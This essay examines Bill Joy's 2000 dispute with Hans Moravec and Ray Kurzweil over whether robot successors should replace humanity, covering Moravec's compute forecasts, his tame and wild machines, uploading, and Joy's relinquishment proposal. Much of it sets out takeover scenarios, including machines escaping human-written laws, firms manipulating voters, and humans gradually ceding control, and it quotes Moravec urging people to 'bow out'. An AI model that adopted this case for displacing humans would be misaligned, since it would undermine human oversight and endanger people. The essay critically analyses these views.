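# Bill Joy's dispute with Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil over robot successors

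## The case Moravec and Kurzweil made for robot successors

In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*, warning about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He singled out Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the robot successors he dreaded. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected intelligent machines to replace humanity and thought people should welcome them as parents welcome children. Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, expected people to merge with their machines until nobody could tell the two apart. Joy thought humanity might well be lost either way. The three men took part in a symposium at Stanford that year, and AI researchers have been arguing about robot successors again since about 2015.

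The participants often ran three questions together: whether machines will become humanity's successors, replacing it as the leading form of intelligent life, whether anyone could stop them, and whether it would be bad if they did. Moravec answered yes to the first and no to the other two. He gave a different kind of reason for each answer, so a reader can accept his engineering and reject his ethics, roughly as Joy did.

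### A second line of inheritance

Moravec made the case in *Mind Children* (1988) and reworked it in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999). John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, advised Harvard University Press to publish the earlier book. He predicted in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) that most readers would find some of the book's ideas convincing and others not.

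The argument begins with the origin of life. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. On his account, organic molecules at first helped the clay replicate, then became good at replicating themselves, and eventually displaced the clay. This kind of change is called a genetic takeover. Several of the writers Tyler quotes in *A. G. Cairns-Smith* point out that there is little experimental evidence for the clay theory. Moravec needed only the pattern, in which one carrier of heredity helps another develop and is then replaced by it.

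Moravec thought that inheritance was changing carriers again, this time from genes to culture. Most animals hand down nearly everything through their genes. People also hand down a growing store of knowledge, held in nervous systems, libraries and computers. For now, living people have to learn this knowledge, apply it and add to it. But machines do more of that work every year, and Moravec expected that they would eventually be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. He wrote that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without human beings.

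Moravec called robot successors mind children. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), a bookseller asked why he considered them descendants, and he answered that they could hardly be descended from anyone else. He argued that a baby grows by chemical processes much like those that make bacteria, whereas human minds would shape a robot on purpose, and that our thoughts represent who we are better than the biochemistry of our cells does. He compared the change to music's move from vinyl records to CDs, where "it is the tune that matters, not the platter." The first robots would start with human "values, skills and dreams", and only the medium would change.

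Much of this is easy to accept. An adopted child who takes on a family's language, trade and jokes has inherited something real without sharing any of its genes. But the word "child" also implies things like affection and some expectation of care in old age, and Moravec's case relies on those too.

### How much computer a brain needs

The case for robot successors matters only if somebody can build them. Moravec spent most of the 1970s trying to get a robot across a room, which taught him how much computation ordinary vision takes. He used that experience to estimate the brain's computing power.

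His yardstick was the retina, whose circuits are unusually well understood. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec reasoned that it watches about a million small regions of the image and performs about ten detections of an edge or a movement per second in each. That makes 10 million detections per second. An efficient computer program needs at least 100 instructions for each one, so a computer would have to execute a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), to keep up. The tissue that does this work weighs about 0.02 grams. Scaling up by weight gives:

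- 1,000 MIPS ÷ 0.02 grams = 50,000 MIPS per gram of neural tissue
- 50,000 MIPS × 1,500 grams = 75 million MIPS for a whole brain, which he rounded to 100 million

Moravec concluded that a typical personal computer of 1999 was at least a million times too weak, although by his own figures high-end desktops had just reached 1,000 MIPS, a hundred-thousandth of the target. A millionfold increase takes twenty doublings. Computer power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, a rate that would close the gap in twenty years, but he allowed thirty or forty. He expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

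The doubtful step is the scaling by weight, which assumes that a gram of cortex does about as much computing as a gram of retina. Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he had started from the same billion operations for the retina but arrived at ten trillion per second for the brain, a tenth of the later total. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error shifts the hardware forecast by little more than three years.

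Moravec expected engineers to develop the software by retracing evolution. Lizard-like robots would come at 5,000 MIPS, mouse-like ones at 100,000, monkey-like ones at 5 million and humanlike ones at 100 million, with each generation earning enough to pay for the next. He said the evidence would count against him if computers had the power of a whole brain and robots still lacked some particular human or animal skill, because brains must then have an ingredient that computers do not.

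Joy accepted the forecast but disagreed with Moravec and Kurzweil about what should follow. Until 1999 he had believed that the steady improvement of computer chips would run into physical limits around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, changed his mind. Joy wrote that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". This is the same factor that Moravec had calculated from the retina, on a slightly faster timetable.

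### Marsupials, taxes and tame machines

In a passage of *Robot* that Joy quoted in his essay, Moravec used natural history to illustrate what would follow if nobody interfered. Ten million years ago, he wrote, sea separated South America from North America, and marsupials filled the south, including pouched counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. After the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals came down from the north. They had slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the marsupials.

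Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people. Robot-run industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and bid up the cost of all three. People, whose labour would no longer be worth buying, could not afford to eat, and "biological humans would be squeezed out of existence". This scenario is harder to dismiss than the robot uprisings in films because no robot in it wishes anyone harm, and good intentions in each machine or firm would not prevent it.

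The process is held off because markets are not completely free. Governments could tax robot companies to keep everyone else in comfort. Moravec had worked out this scheme in 1993, in an essay whose title he reused for the fifth chapter of *Robot*. Automated firms would accumulate money because robots do not shop, while the people who used to sell services to factory workers would lose their customers. Voters would therefore tax the firms and pay the proceeds out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. "Despite my free-market reflexes, I think this is the only answer," he told Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*.

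These companies are Moravec's tame machines. Each would have a very powerful reasoning system to make plans and a much simpler set of built-in rules to set its goals. People would write into those rules something like the whole of corporate law, with human rights, antitrust provisions and a duty to suppress any company that went rogue. Robots would have no vote. Moravec described their condition as "disenfranchised bondage" and did not think it cruel, since engineers could build a robot to enjoy its role. Humans could turn themselves into robots and receive a severance payment, provided they gave up their legal standing as humans and left the Earth.

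Moravec himself pointed out some weaknesses in this protection. A community that taxed its robot companies too heavily would drive them elsewhere. Companies competing for customers would also build ever better models of human psychology and steer people with small nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters whose vigilance is supposed to keep the companies under control.

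Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. Firms would move dangerous research to the asteroids, where land and energy are cheap and there are no taxes. Eventually some parent companies would fail, and their research divisions would keep running in space without owners. These divisions, along with the emigrants who had once been human, are the wild machines, free to redesign themselves as they like. They would develop much faster than the tame economy on Earth. In his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec wrote that the future belongs to the wild intelligences, and promised only that tame ones could be induced to support people "for a while".

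### Bowing out

In the same synopsis, in the sentences that made him notorious, Moravec concedes that robots could displace people from existence, and "rather quickly". He is less alarmed than others because he regards the machines as progeny, "ourselves in more potent form", and as humanity's best hope for a long-term future. He thinks people ought to give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He printed the passage again, almost unchanged, in December 2000, eight months after Joy's attack.

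Apart from the family analogy, Moravec gave two reasons in favor of robot successors. The first was survival. He told the science fiction writer Charles Platt, in a 1995 interview for *Wired*, that the climate might shift, the sun might become unstable or a comet might strike, and that only beings who had changed themselves fundamentally would survive. The second was a value judgment. When Robot Books asked whether humanity would have failed if nobody was left to see the future, Moravec objected that failure implies some outside criterion ("Who knew there was going to be a test!?"). He then gave his own criterion, saying that the evolution of life was the most interesting thing he knew of, that producing offspring that surpass us would be the grandest possible success, and that staying as we are would make us, "by my standards", tragic failures. He offered readers with other standards no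 argument for adopting his.

In *Superhumanism*, the article that came out of his visit, Platt reports telling Moravec that the machines would one day break free and bring about our demise. Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise." He said robots would no more make humanity extinct than a generation of children makes its parents extinct. The comparison fails because parents die whether or not they have children, whereas Moravec's machines would end a line of human generations that could otherwise have continued.

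Platt also asked about people who did not want any of this. "They'll get used to it!" Moravec said, adding that they ought to enjoy it because they would be so rich. In his view, nobody would force them to buy a housecleaning robot, or later to upgrade to one that learns, and then to one that says it is conscious and has only their interests at heart. Each purchase would be voluntary, but nobody would get to choose the result. By Moravec's own account, humanity would not last long once the wild machines took an interest in the Earth, and he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

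Moravec thought the development of robot successors had been unstoppable since the first farming civilizations began to compete with one another 10,000 years ago. Individuals, companies and countries that held back would lose to those that did not, and he called people like himself "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his programme, in which society keeps superintelligent companies law-abiding for generations and banishes from the planet anyone who converts to machinery. When Platt pressed him, he agreed that this tame economy was unstable and said that designing its laws would be the most important thing humanity ever does. But a society that could enforce such laws could enforce a far-reaching technological ban, and Moravec never quite explains why it could not do so earlier.

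### Whether values come down with the line

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that robots descended from humans would share human values. Even if the robots begin with human values, skills and dreams, as Moravec says, they might not keep them, and his own account of the wild machines gives several reasons to think they would not.

When an orphaned company rewrites itself, its built-in laws lose their force because no human voters are there to maintain them. Moravec expected such beings to keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles while they changed everything else. But constitutions would also vary slightly from one being to the next, and the more effective ones would spread, so they too would evolve. "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter," Moravec wrote. Selection keeps whatever helps its bearer to last and multiply, so kindness towards a slow,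 expensive ancestral species would survive only if it gave the beings that showed it such an advantage.

Moravec replied that former humans would probably stay decent ("why choose to become a psychopath?"), and that in a society of immortals with perfect memories a good reputation would matter a great deal, since cheats would find no partners. This is a fair argument about how superintelligent beings would treat one another, but it offers little reassurance to people living on a pension, who have nothing to trade and cannot retaliate. A few paragraphs earlier, Moravec had written that any entity in space that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and that this might routinely happen to humans who waited too long on Earth before converting.

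Moravec's marsupial example also suggests that kinship would not protect humans, since the marsupials shared an ancestor with the placental mammals and this did not save them. He seems to concede as much in his proposals for tame machines. If descent were enough to make the machines care for humans, nobody would need to write human rights into their motives and set other machines to police them.

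Moravec could give up on robots sharing human values and still call the outcome good because richer and more interesting minds would fill the universe. That position is consistent, but it no longer relies on comparing robots to children. People would have to be pleased that something magnificent will exist after them, even if it cares about nothing they cared about.

### Kurzweil's merger and the replacement of the brain

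Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) seems to offer a way round the difficulty. If people themselves become the successors, values cannot be lost in passing from one generation to the next. In *The Web Within Us*, Kurzweil (1999) wrote that there would be no clear distinction between human and machine intelligence by the second half of the 21st century. Medical implants would come first. Doctors were already treating Parkinson's disease with brain implants, and scientists at Emory University had given a paralysed stroke patient an electrode that let him communicate by computer. In the 2020s, healthy people would get implants to improve their memory and senses. *'Human' machines*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Kurzweil expected most people to have implants during that decade, scanners to be able to capture a whole brain between 2020 and 2025, and a $1,000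 computer to have a brain's processing power.

The scanners were for uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from the brain into a computer, which writers of the time also called downloading. United Church of God's *There Were Cyborgs on the Earth in Those Days* quotes Kurzweil's proposal to "literally copy it, connection by connection, synapse by synapse". He expected people to miss their carbon-based bodies about as much as they missed vinyl records, a comparison close to Moravec's joke about the tune and the platter.

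Moravec and Kurzweil shared most of their ideas. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, treat Moravec's work as the seminal statement and Kurzweil as its popularizer. The best-known description of uploading comes from Moravec's *Mind Children*, and Leithauser (1989) reproduced it at length in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*. A robot surgeon studies a thin layer of an awake patient's brain tissue and writes a program that imitates it. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes let the program override the real neurons, so he can switch back and forth to check that he feels no difference. Once he is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, suctions out the redundant tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer. In a gentler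 version, a computer connected to the bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain monitors their signals for years, learns to imitate them, and takes over function by function as the brain ages.

The argument is persuasive because each step is small. Replacing one layer of the brain, or one neuron, surely does not end a person, so at what point would the person end? Moravec had put this puzzle to a classmate in high school.

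The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose found a flaw in the button test. Reviewing *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, he pointed out that a patient might well fail to notice the loss of a small part of his cortex. As the surgeon removes more, less of the patient remains to notice any loss, so his awareness could fade out entirely while every test came back satisfactory. The patient's reports are weak evidence because the operation removes the faculty the test relies on.

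Penrose's larger complaint was that Moravec treated as settled the disputed assumption that thinking is computation and that the right computation is conscious whatever it runs on. If the philosopher John Searle was right, machines might imitate a brain perfectly and feel nothing, and humanity would be handing the planet to "insentient robots". Penrose believed that conscious thought involves physical processes no computer can carry out. On his view, computers would never truly understand anything, and people would stay in charge. He accepted that if the computational view was correct, people would have to face something like Moravec's future. He also found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust an evolutionary process among machines.

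Leithauser's worry would remain even if the operation worked. He suggested that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that man may make himself extinct on the day he makes himself immortal. Merger may not secure human values either. In Moravec's scheme, converted humans compete in space alongside the orphaned companies, swapping design tips and rebuilding themselves until their different origins no longer show. This competition gives an uploaded person the same reasons to change as any other wild machine.

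Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, was the harshest early critic. He called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt. Some years later he explained his objection to the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen, who published the conversation as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. Weizenbaum said that debating technical feasibility with people like Moravec was a losing game, and that machines of that kind were generations away in any case. He worried about the picture of a human being as nothing more than an information processor, whether or not the machines would work. The Nazis had portrayed Jews as vermin before they murdered them, and he thought that machine metaphors, like vermin metaphors, destroy reverence for people and make their end seem bearable.

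The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who wanted everyone to have a pension from birth, and Weizenbaum conceded that Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of his mirror. But Weizenbaum's objection does not depend on any forecast, because Moravec had set out to make the end of humanity seem bearable, and readers he persuades will hold that view whether the robots arrive in 2040 or never.

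## Joy's objections

Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction. In the autumn of 1998, at George Gilder's Telecosm conference, he was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil and Searle had just shared a panel, and they continued their argument. As Joy remembered it, Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle, whose doubts about machine consciousness Penrose had cited against Moravec, said this couldn't happen because the robots couldn't be conscious. Joy respected Kurzweil as an inventor and was taken aback to hear him call such a future a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

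Joy was most troubled by a long quotation about what would happen once machines could do everything better than people. Readers learned only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. The passage came from Kaczynski's 35,000-word manifesto. *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that he sent the manifesto to two newspapers in 1995 and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane" but saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage. He began handing friends the book that quoted it and watching their faces as they found out who had written the passage. When he came across Moravec's *Robot*, he showed them that too.

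Joy flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with one of these friends, Danny Hillis, who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, which is almost what Moravec had told Platt. This forecast is probably right, but people get used to losses as well as gains. Someone who has adapted to a silicon body may no longer be able to tell what is missing, for the reason Penrose gave about the button test. Joy did not make this argument and wrote only that Hillis seemed at peace with the process and its risks, "while I was not".

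Most of the essay that came out of these conversations concerns weapons and accidents rather than robot successors. Garreau (2000) reported in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* that Joy had worked on it for six months and meant it to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb. Joy's main worry was that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR, could copy themselves, so that an engineered virus, unlike a bomb, could keep spreading after its release. Building a nuclear weapon had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while GNR weapons might require only knowledge, so a single person could make one. Joy's example came from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, releases a disease that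 kills selectively. Markoff (2000), a newspaper article announcing the essay that March, also mentioned the threat from "a small group or even an individual" near the top.

Everyone, including Moravec, would agree that a plague released by a madman is bad, so such dangers don't bear on whether robot successors would be welcome. Joy discussed succession in only a few scattered passages and never listed his objections to it. He made five, and he argued for some much more than for others.

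### Whether the robots would be us

Joy's objection about identity is two sentences long. He asks what the chances are that people downloaded into machines would still be "ourselves or even human". He answers that a robotic existence would probably not be like a human one in any sense we understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He introduces this answer with "It seems to me" and gives no reasons for it.

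Joy was making several claims at once, and they needed support. A copy of someone's brain might be human in character and still be a different person from the original. Or a person might survive the operation but, over centuries of rebuilding, stop resembling a human being, as Moravec expected the emigrants to do. Neither possibility settles whether robots that were never people could be humanity's children. Joy's claim that they would be so "in no sense" is too strong, since Moravec had specified that the robots would inherit human knowledge and skills. Joy could have argued that this kind of inheritance doesn't make anyone a parent, but he didn't.

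Joy could have drawn on Searle's claim that robots cannot be conscious. If Searle was right, a downloaded mind is not a person, so the question of whether it is the same person does not arise. Joy reports the claim without saying whether he believes it. The philosopher Max More, replying for the transhumanist Extropy Institute in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's comments about losing our humanity "frustratingly offhand". More disliked nearly everything in the essay, but this complaint is fair. He was wrong to add that Joy never discusses Kurzweil's idea of a gradual merger with machines, although Joy says little about it beyond these two sentences and some later remarks on immortality.

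### Gray goo and crabgrass

Joy's second objection, in a passage on nanotechnology, is about value. In *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler had imagined machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Some might out-compete real bacteria, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem. The name was meant to convey that replicators capable of wiping out life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. They could be "superior in an evolutionary sense, but this need not make them valuable".

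That last sentence appears outside the essay's indented quotation from Drexler, so it reads as Joy's own, but the wording is Drexler's, almost unchanged.

The argument is good regardless of who wrote it, and it applies to more than nanotechnology. If displacing every rival were enough to make something worth having, then gray goo, which would displace everything, would be the best thing that ever happened to the Earth. Nobody believes that, so anyone who recommends a successor has to say what other merit it would have and why it would have it. Moravec's marsupial example shows only that better competitors win, which may help him predict that the robots will win but is no reason to be pleased about it.

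Moravec did see another merit in the machines, because he expected their minds to be richer and more interesting than ours. The crabgrass argument doesn't refute this, but he would still need to explain why selection among wild machines would favour interesting minds over dull ones that spread faster. Joy never put this to him. He borrowed the crabgrass argument and used it only against nanotechnology, although it is the most damaging objection to Moravec's ethics.

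### A programmer's doubts

The third objection, about competence, is Joy's own, and his experience qualified him to make it. He had written much of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that helped run the early internet, and had designed microprocessors. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and reported that "they are not nearly there yet". He concluded that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things, and that the robotic future would probably not work out as well as some imagined. He thought his grandmother, a nurse who distrusted the overuse of antibiotics, would have found it arrogant to design a "replacement species" when people have so much trouble making relatively simple things work.

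Joy uses cases as well as experience to argue that when people change one part of a complicated system, the other parts react in ways they did not plan for. Overuse of antibiotics produced resistant bacteria, and spraying DDT against malarial mosquitoes produced mosquitoes that DDT did not kill.

People who can't write reliable software might still build a dangerous superintelligent robot, because a machine doesn't have to be reliable to be powerful. By Joy's account, Berkeley Unix was so successful that he never finished his PhD, and he then took a job fixing it to be reliable. The danger is a machine capable enough to take over but faulty in some way its makers missed. Programmers ordinarily ship a product, wait for complaints and release a repair. Nobody could repair a mistake in humanity's replacement if the people who would object to it were gone.

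Moravec could answer that nobody would design the successors all at once, and that the market would eliminate failures because each generation of robots would have to succeed commercially. But buyers would reject robots for cleaning badly. They could not test how a robot's distant descendants would behave once those descendants had no customers.

The objection is sound, but it concerns only the odds that the succession will be botched. It gives no reason to reject a succession that goes well, so someone who shares Moravec's hopes could accept all of it and ask for better engineering.

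### How nobody decides

Joy took his fourth objection from Kaczynski, and it is the most fully worked out of the five. The passage considers two cases.

In Kaczynski's first scenario, people let the machines make their own decisions. He thought people would let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions turned out better, without anyone deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

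In the second case, humans keep control, but the large systems belong to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, while a humane one might reduce the birth rate until the masses died out. If the elite were kind, it would keep people fed, healthy and occupied with hobbies, and would treat the dissatisfied until they were content. Kaczynski wrote that these people might be happy but would have the status of "domestic animals". This last version closely resembles the outcome Moravec presented as good, in which humanity lives on a pension.

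The second case is weaker than the first. Kaczynski assumes that a small elite must end up in control because one already is, and he leaves out any arrangement in which voters keep a share of the power. A long series of reasonable choices, each making the next harder to refuse, would be enough to bring about the first case, even without a villain or an elite.

Joy added evidence that experts can drift in this way too. The United States began building the atomic bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first. When Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps stop, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued for going on. Joy thought the work most likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was so close. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the bomb was dropped because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". Governments at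 least controlled that project, whereas corporations were developing GNR for profit, and Joy thought the world was heading into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had overlooked the many forces that can slow a new technology. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear power plant in every home, before protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and arms treaties slowed the nuclear industry to a crawl. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable in early 1999, but within a year Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds and consumers were boycotting modified foods. Brown and Duguid also thought that a warning like Joy's could help prevent what it predicted.

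This argument answers "no brakes" well, but it answers Kaczynski less well. The public resisted reactors and modified crops because it feared or disliked them, and people would have much less to protest about if machines' decisions brought better results. Brown and Duguid also relied on the claim that robots could not learn "in any significant way", which was reasonable in 2000 but is false now.

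Even if the drift argument succeeds, it shows only that humanity might be replaced without ever having agreed to it, not that the replacement would be bad. Moravec thought it was enough that every purchase along the way would be voluntary. Joy wanted people to agree "as a species" on where they were going before they went. Many readers will feel that a change this large calls for such an agreement, even if it turns out well, but Joy said little about how billions of people could reach one.

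### Eternity or fraternity

Joy's last objection is to the goal itself, and he took his terms from the French writer Jacques Attali, who described how dreams of utopia had changed over time. People first hoped for eternity, reached through death. Later, some imagined an ideal city of liberty, and others, seeing that the liberty of some deprived others of theirs, sought equality. Attali proposed a fourth utopia, fraternity, in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others. Joy said this crystallized his problem with Kurzweil's dream, which was to reach eternity through technology.

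He recommended the Dalai Lama's ethics of compassion in the same spirit, along with Thoreau's remark that people are rich in proportion to what they can afford to leave alone. This explains what Joy cared about, but it isn't much of an argument, because he never shows that the two utopias conflict. People who live for a thousand years might be as kind as people who live for eighty, and curing a stranger's fatal illness is a fairly clear example of fraternity. More pressed this point, describing ageing and death as a "serial extinction of humanity", happening one person at a time. He found it indefensible to hold back technologies that might end it.

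More's point does not answer Joy's objection that pursuing near immortality raises the risk of extinction. People who would like to live for centuries may still refuse a gamble that could kill everyone, including those who never asked for longer lives. The strength of this objection depends on the odds. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil himself gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". More was prepared to take such risks. He wrote that he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival. Here he and Joy disagree about what matters, so better forecasts would not settle the disagreement.

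The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* argues that while people can still refuse, they should examine the supposed benefits of human extinction as well as the technology that might cause it. Joy began to do this with Kurzweil's promise of long life, but he never addressed Moravec's promise of a universe full of minds greater than ours. Moravec's promise is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on benefiting anyone now alive.

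### Shields and escape

Joy considered two proposals before making his own. Some people suggested leaving the Earth quickly by sending out probes that would travel from star to star and copy themselves. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the majority of humanity left behind, and he doubted that the emigrants would escape their problems. He could have added that the probes are self-replicating machines, which he feared, and that Moravec's forecast has the wild machines living in space.

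The other proposal was to build defences. Joy began with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had thought that local defences might stop all but a few percent of the missiles, but that a complete national umbrella was nonsense. Letting a few percent through would matter far more with something that replicates, since a single survivor could multiply again. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would work as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that nothing could prevent this one from doing the same.

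Joy wrote only that "similar difficulties" apply to shields against robotics and genetic engineering, and that the side effects of building such shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. This dismisses defences much too quickly. A vaccine is a defence against an engineered virus, and nobody thinks vaccines are as dangerous as plagues. His argument is stronger for robots, because Moravec's shield consists of tame companies that police one another, and they protect people only as long as they stay tame.

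### Relinquishment

Joy concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Kaczynski had the same fears but drew a far more drastic conclusion, that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences", as quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Unabomber Was an AI Doomer Obviously*. Joy wanted to keep most of the system. He thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, and he wrote of relinquishing only "certain" GNR technologies, so More overstated the proposal when he read Joy as wanting to give up all three fields. But Joy was easy to misread because he never said which technologies or knowledge to give up. Kurzweil soon offered a narrower version of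 the proposal under nearly the same name.

Joy said enforcement would require inspectors to check compliance online as well as in laboratories, on an unprecedented scale. Companies would have to open up their work, presumably in return for new protection for their intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and would blow the whistle on violators "even at high personal cost". He was encouraged that Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the atomic bomb project, had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

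Joy admitted that a ban on dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would be harder to enforce than controls on nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that others can measure, and civilian and military uses of the atom are reasonably easy to separate. He said that the difficulty of verification is directly proportional to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work, and that GNR does not divide clearly into commercial and military uses. The last step might also come suddenly, without a detectable event like a test explosion. By Joy's own rule, robotics is close to the worst case. An oath would help a little, but it binds only those who take it, and Hillis, Kurzweil and Moravec would have seen no reason to report the work.

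### The biological weapons precedent

Joy argued that relinquishment can work, citing as a "shining example" the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. He reasoned that the weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer without them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 made this relinquishment part of international law.

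Joy does not mention that the Soviet Union, after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, secretly expanded its own programme into the largest the world has known, hiding much of it inside a civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Defectors later described the programme to Western governments, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. All this was public knowledge when Joy was writing. In a footnote he cites a talk by Matthew Meselson, the biologist whose team had traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the facility.

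The American decision still makes sense despite the Soviet cheating, because a rich country with nuclear weapons has little to gain from inventing a cheap weapon that its enemies could copy. The precedent does show that a great power can give up a weapon alone, for selfish reasons, without obvious harm to itself.

The precedent shows less than Joy needed. The United States coexisted with a huge illegal programme for nearly two decades because the weapons stayed in storage. If the danger is a machine that can copy itself and displace humanity, one successful secret programme is enough, even if everyone else holds back. Max More similarly argued that partial relinquishment would disarm the responsible and leave power with the worst people.

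The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also differs from what Joy proposed. It banned weapons but allowed peaceful research on dangerous germs, which gave cover to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge itself. He also called for a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons", but the convention did not provide for inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which he also mentions, does provide for them and would have been a better model, although nerve gas, unlike the technologies Joy feared, does not copy itself and has no mass market.

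Joy's own essay contains a closer but discouraging parallel. In 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with a plan to put atomic energy under the control of an international agency. Joy described the proposal behind the plan as a form of relinquishment. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

Joy seems to have felt the difficulty himself. In a telephone interview just before publication, he told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world, where he had said they were happening. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a *Wired* interview by Reiss (2003), he stood by everything he had written and wished only that people reading it on the web could tell his words from the Unabomber's. He still wanted an oath, but said he was not asking for government control and that scientists would have to police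 themselves. It is hard to see how self-policing could supply inspections on an unprecedented scale. Asked what would get scientists to accept being told what to do, he answered, "Catastrophe." By then he had written two follow-up book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought people no longer needed after the attacks of September 2001. The second set out what to do, and he was holding it back because he was not satisfied with its recommendations.

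## How Moravec and Kurzweil answered

On 1 April 2000, less than a month after Joy's essay was published, he, Moravec and Kurzweil appeared together at a Stanford symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized it in response to the books that Kurzweil and Moravec had published the year before. The webcast's description, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, included a question about Kurzweil and Moravec's forecast: "Reasonable fact or complete fiction?" The other speakers included Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist, Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, and John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming.

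Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* (2000), an attendee's account, puts the audience at 700 to 800. Hofstadter told them that he had stacked the panel with people who already assumed that a machine could have something like a mind. The panel therefore had no one to defend Searle's objection, and could discuss whether anyone should want robot successors.

Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil mocked Joy with an invented press release in which Joy announced that he was stopping all work on software and hardware because it might harm the world. The audience laughed. The joke implied that relinquishment meant giving up everything, which Joy had not proposed. Less than half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that going full speed ahead on every line of research was probably naive, which was close to the position he would publish in October.

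### Moravec on stage

Organism.earth's transcript of Moravec's talk does not name the speaker, but the site's *Hans Moravec* page lists it among his works. The speaker also describes the same generations of robots that Moravec described elsewhere, starting with the lizard and the mouse.

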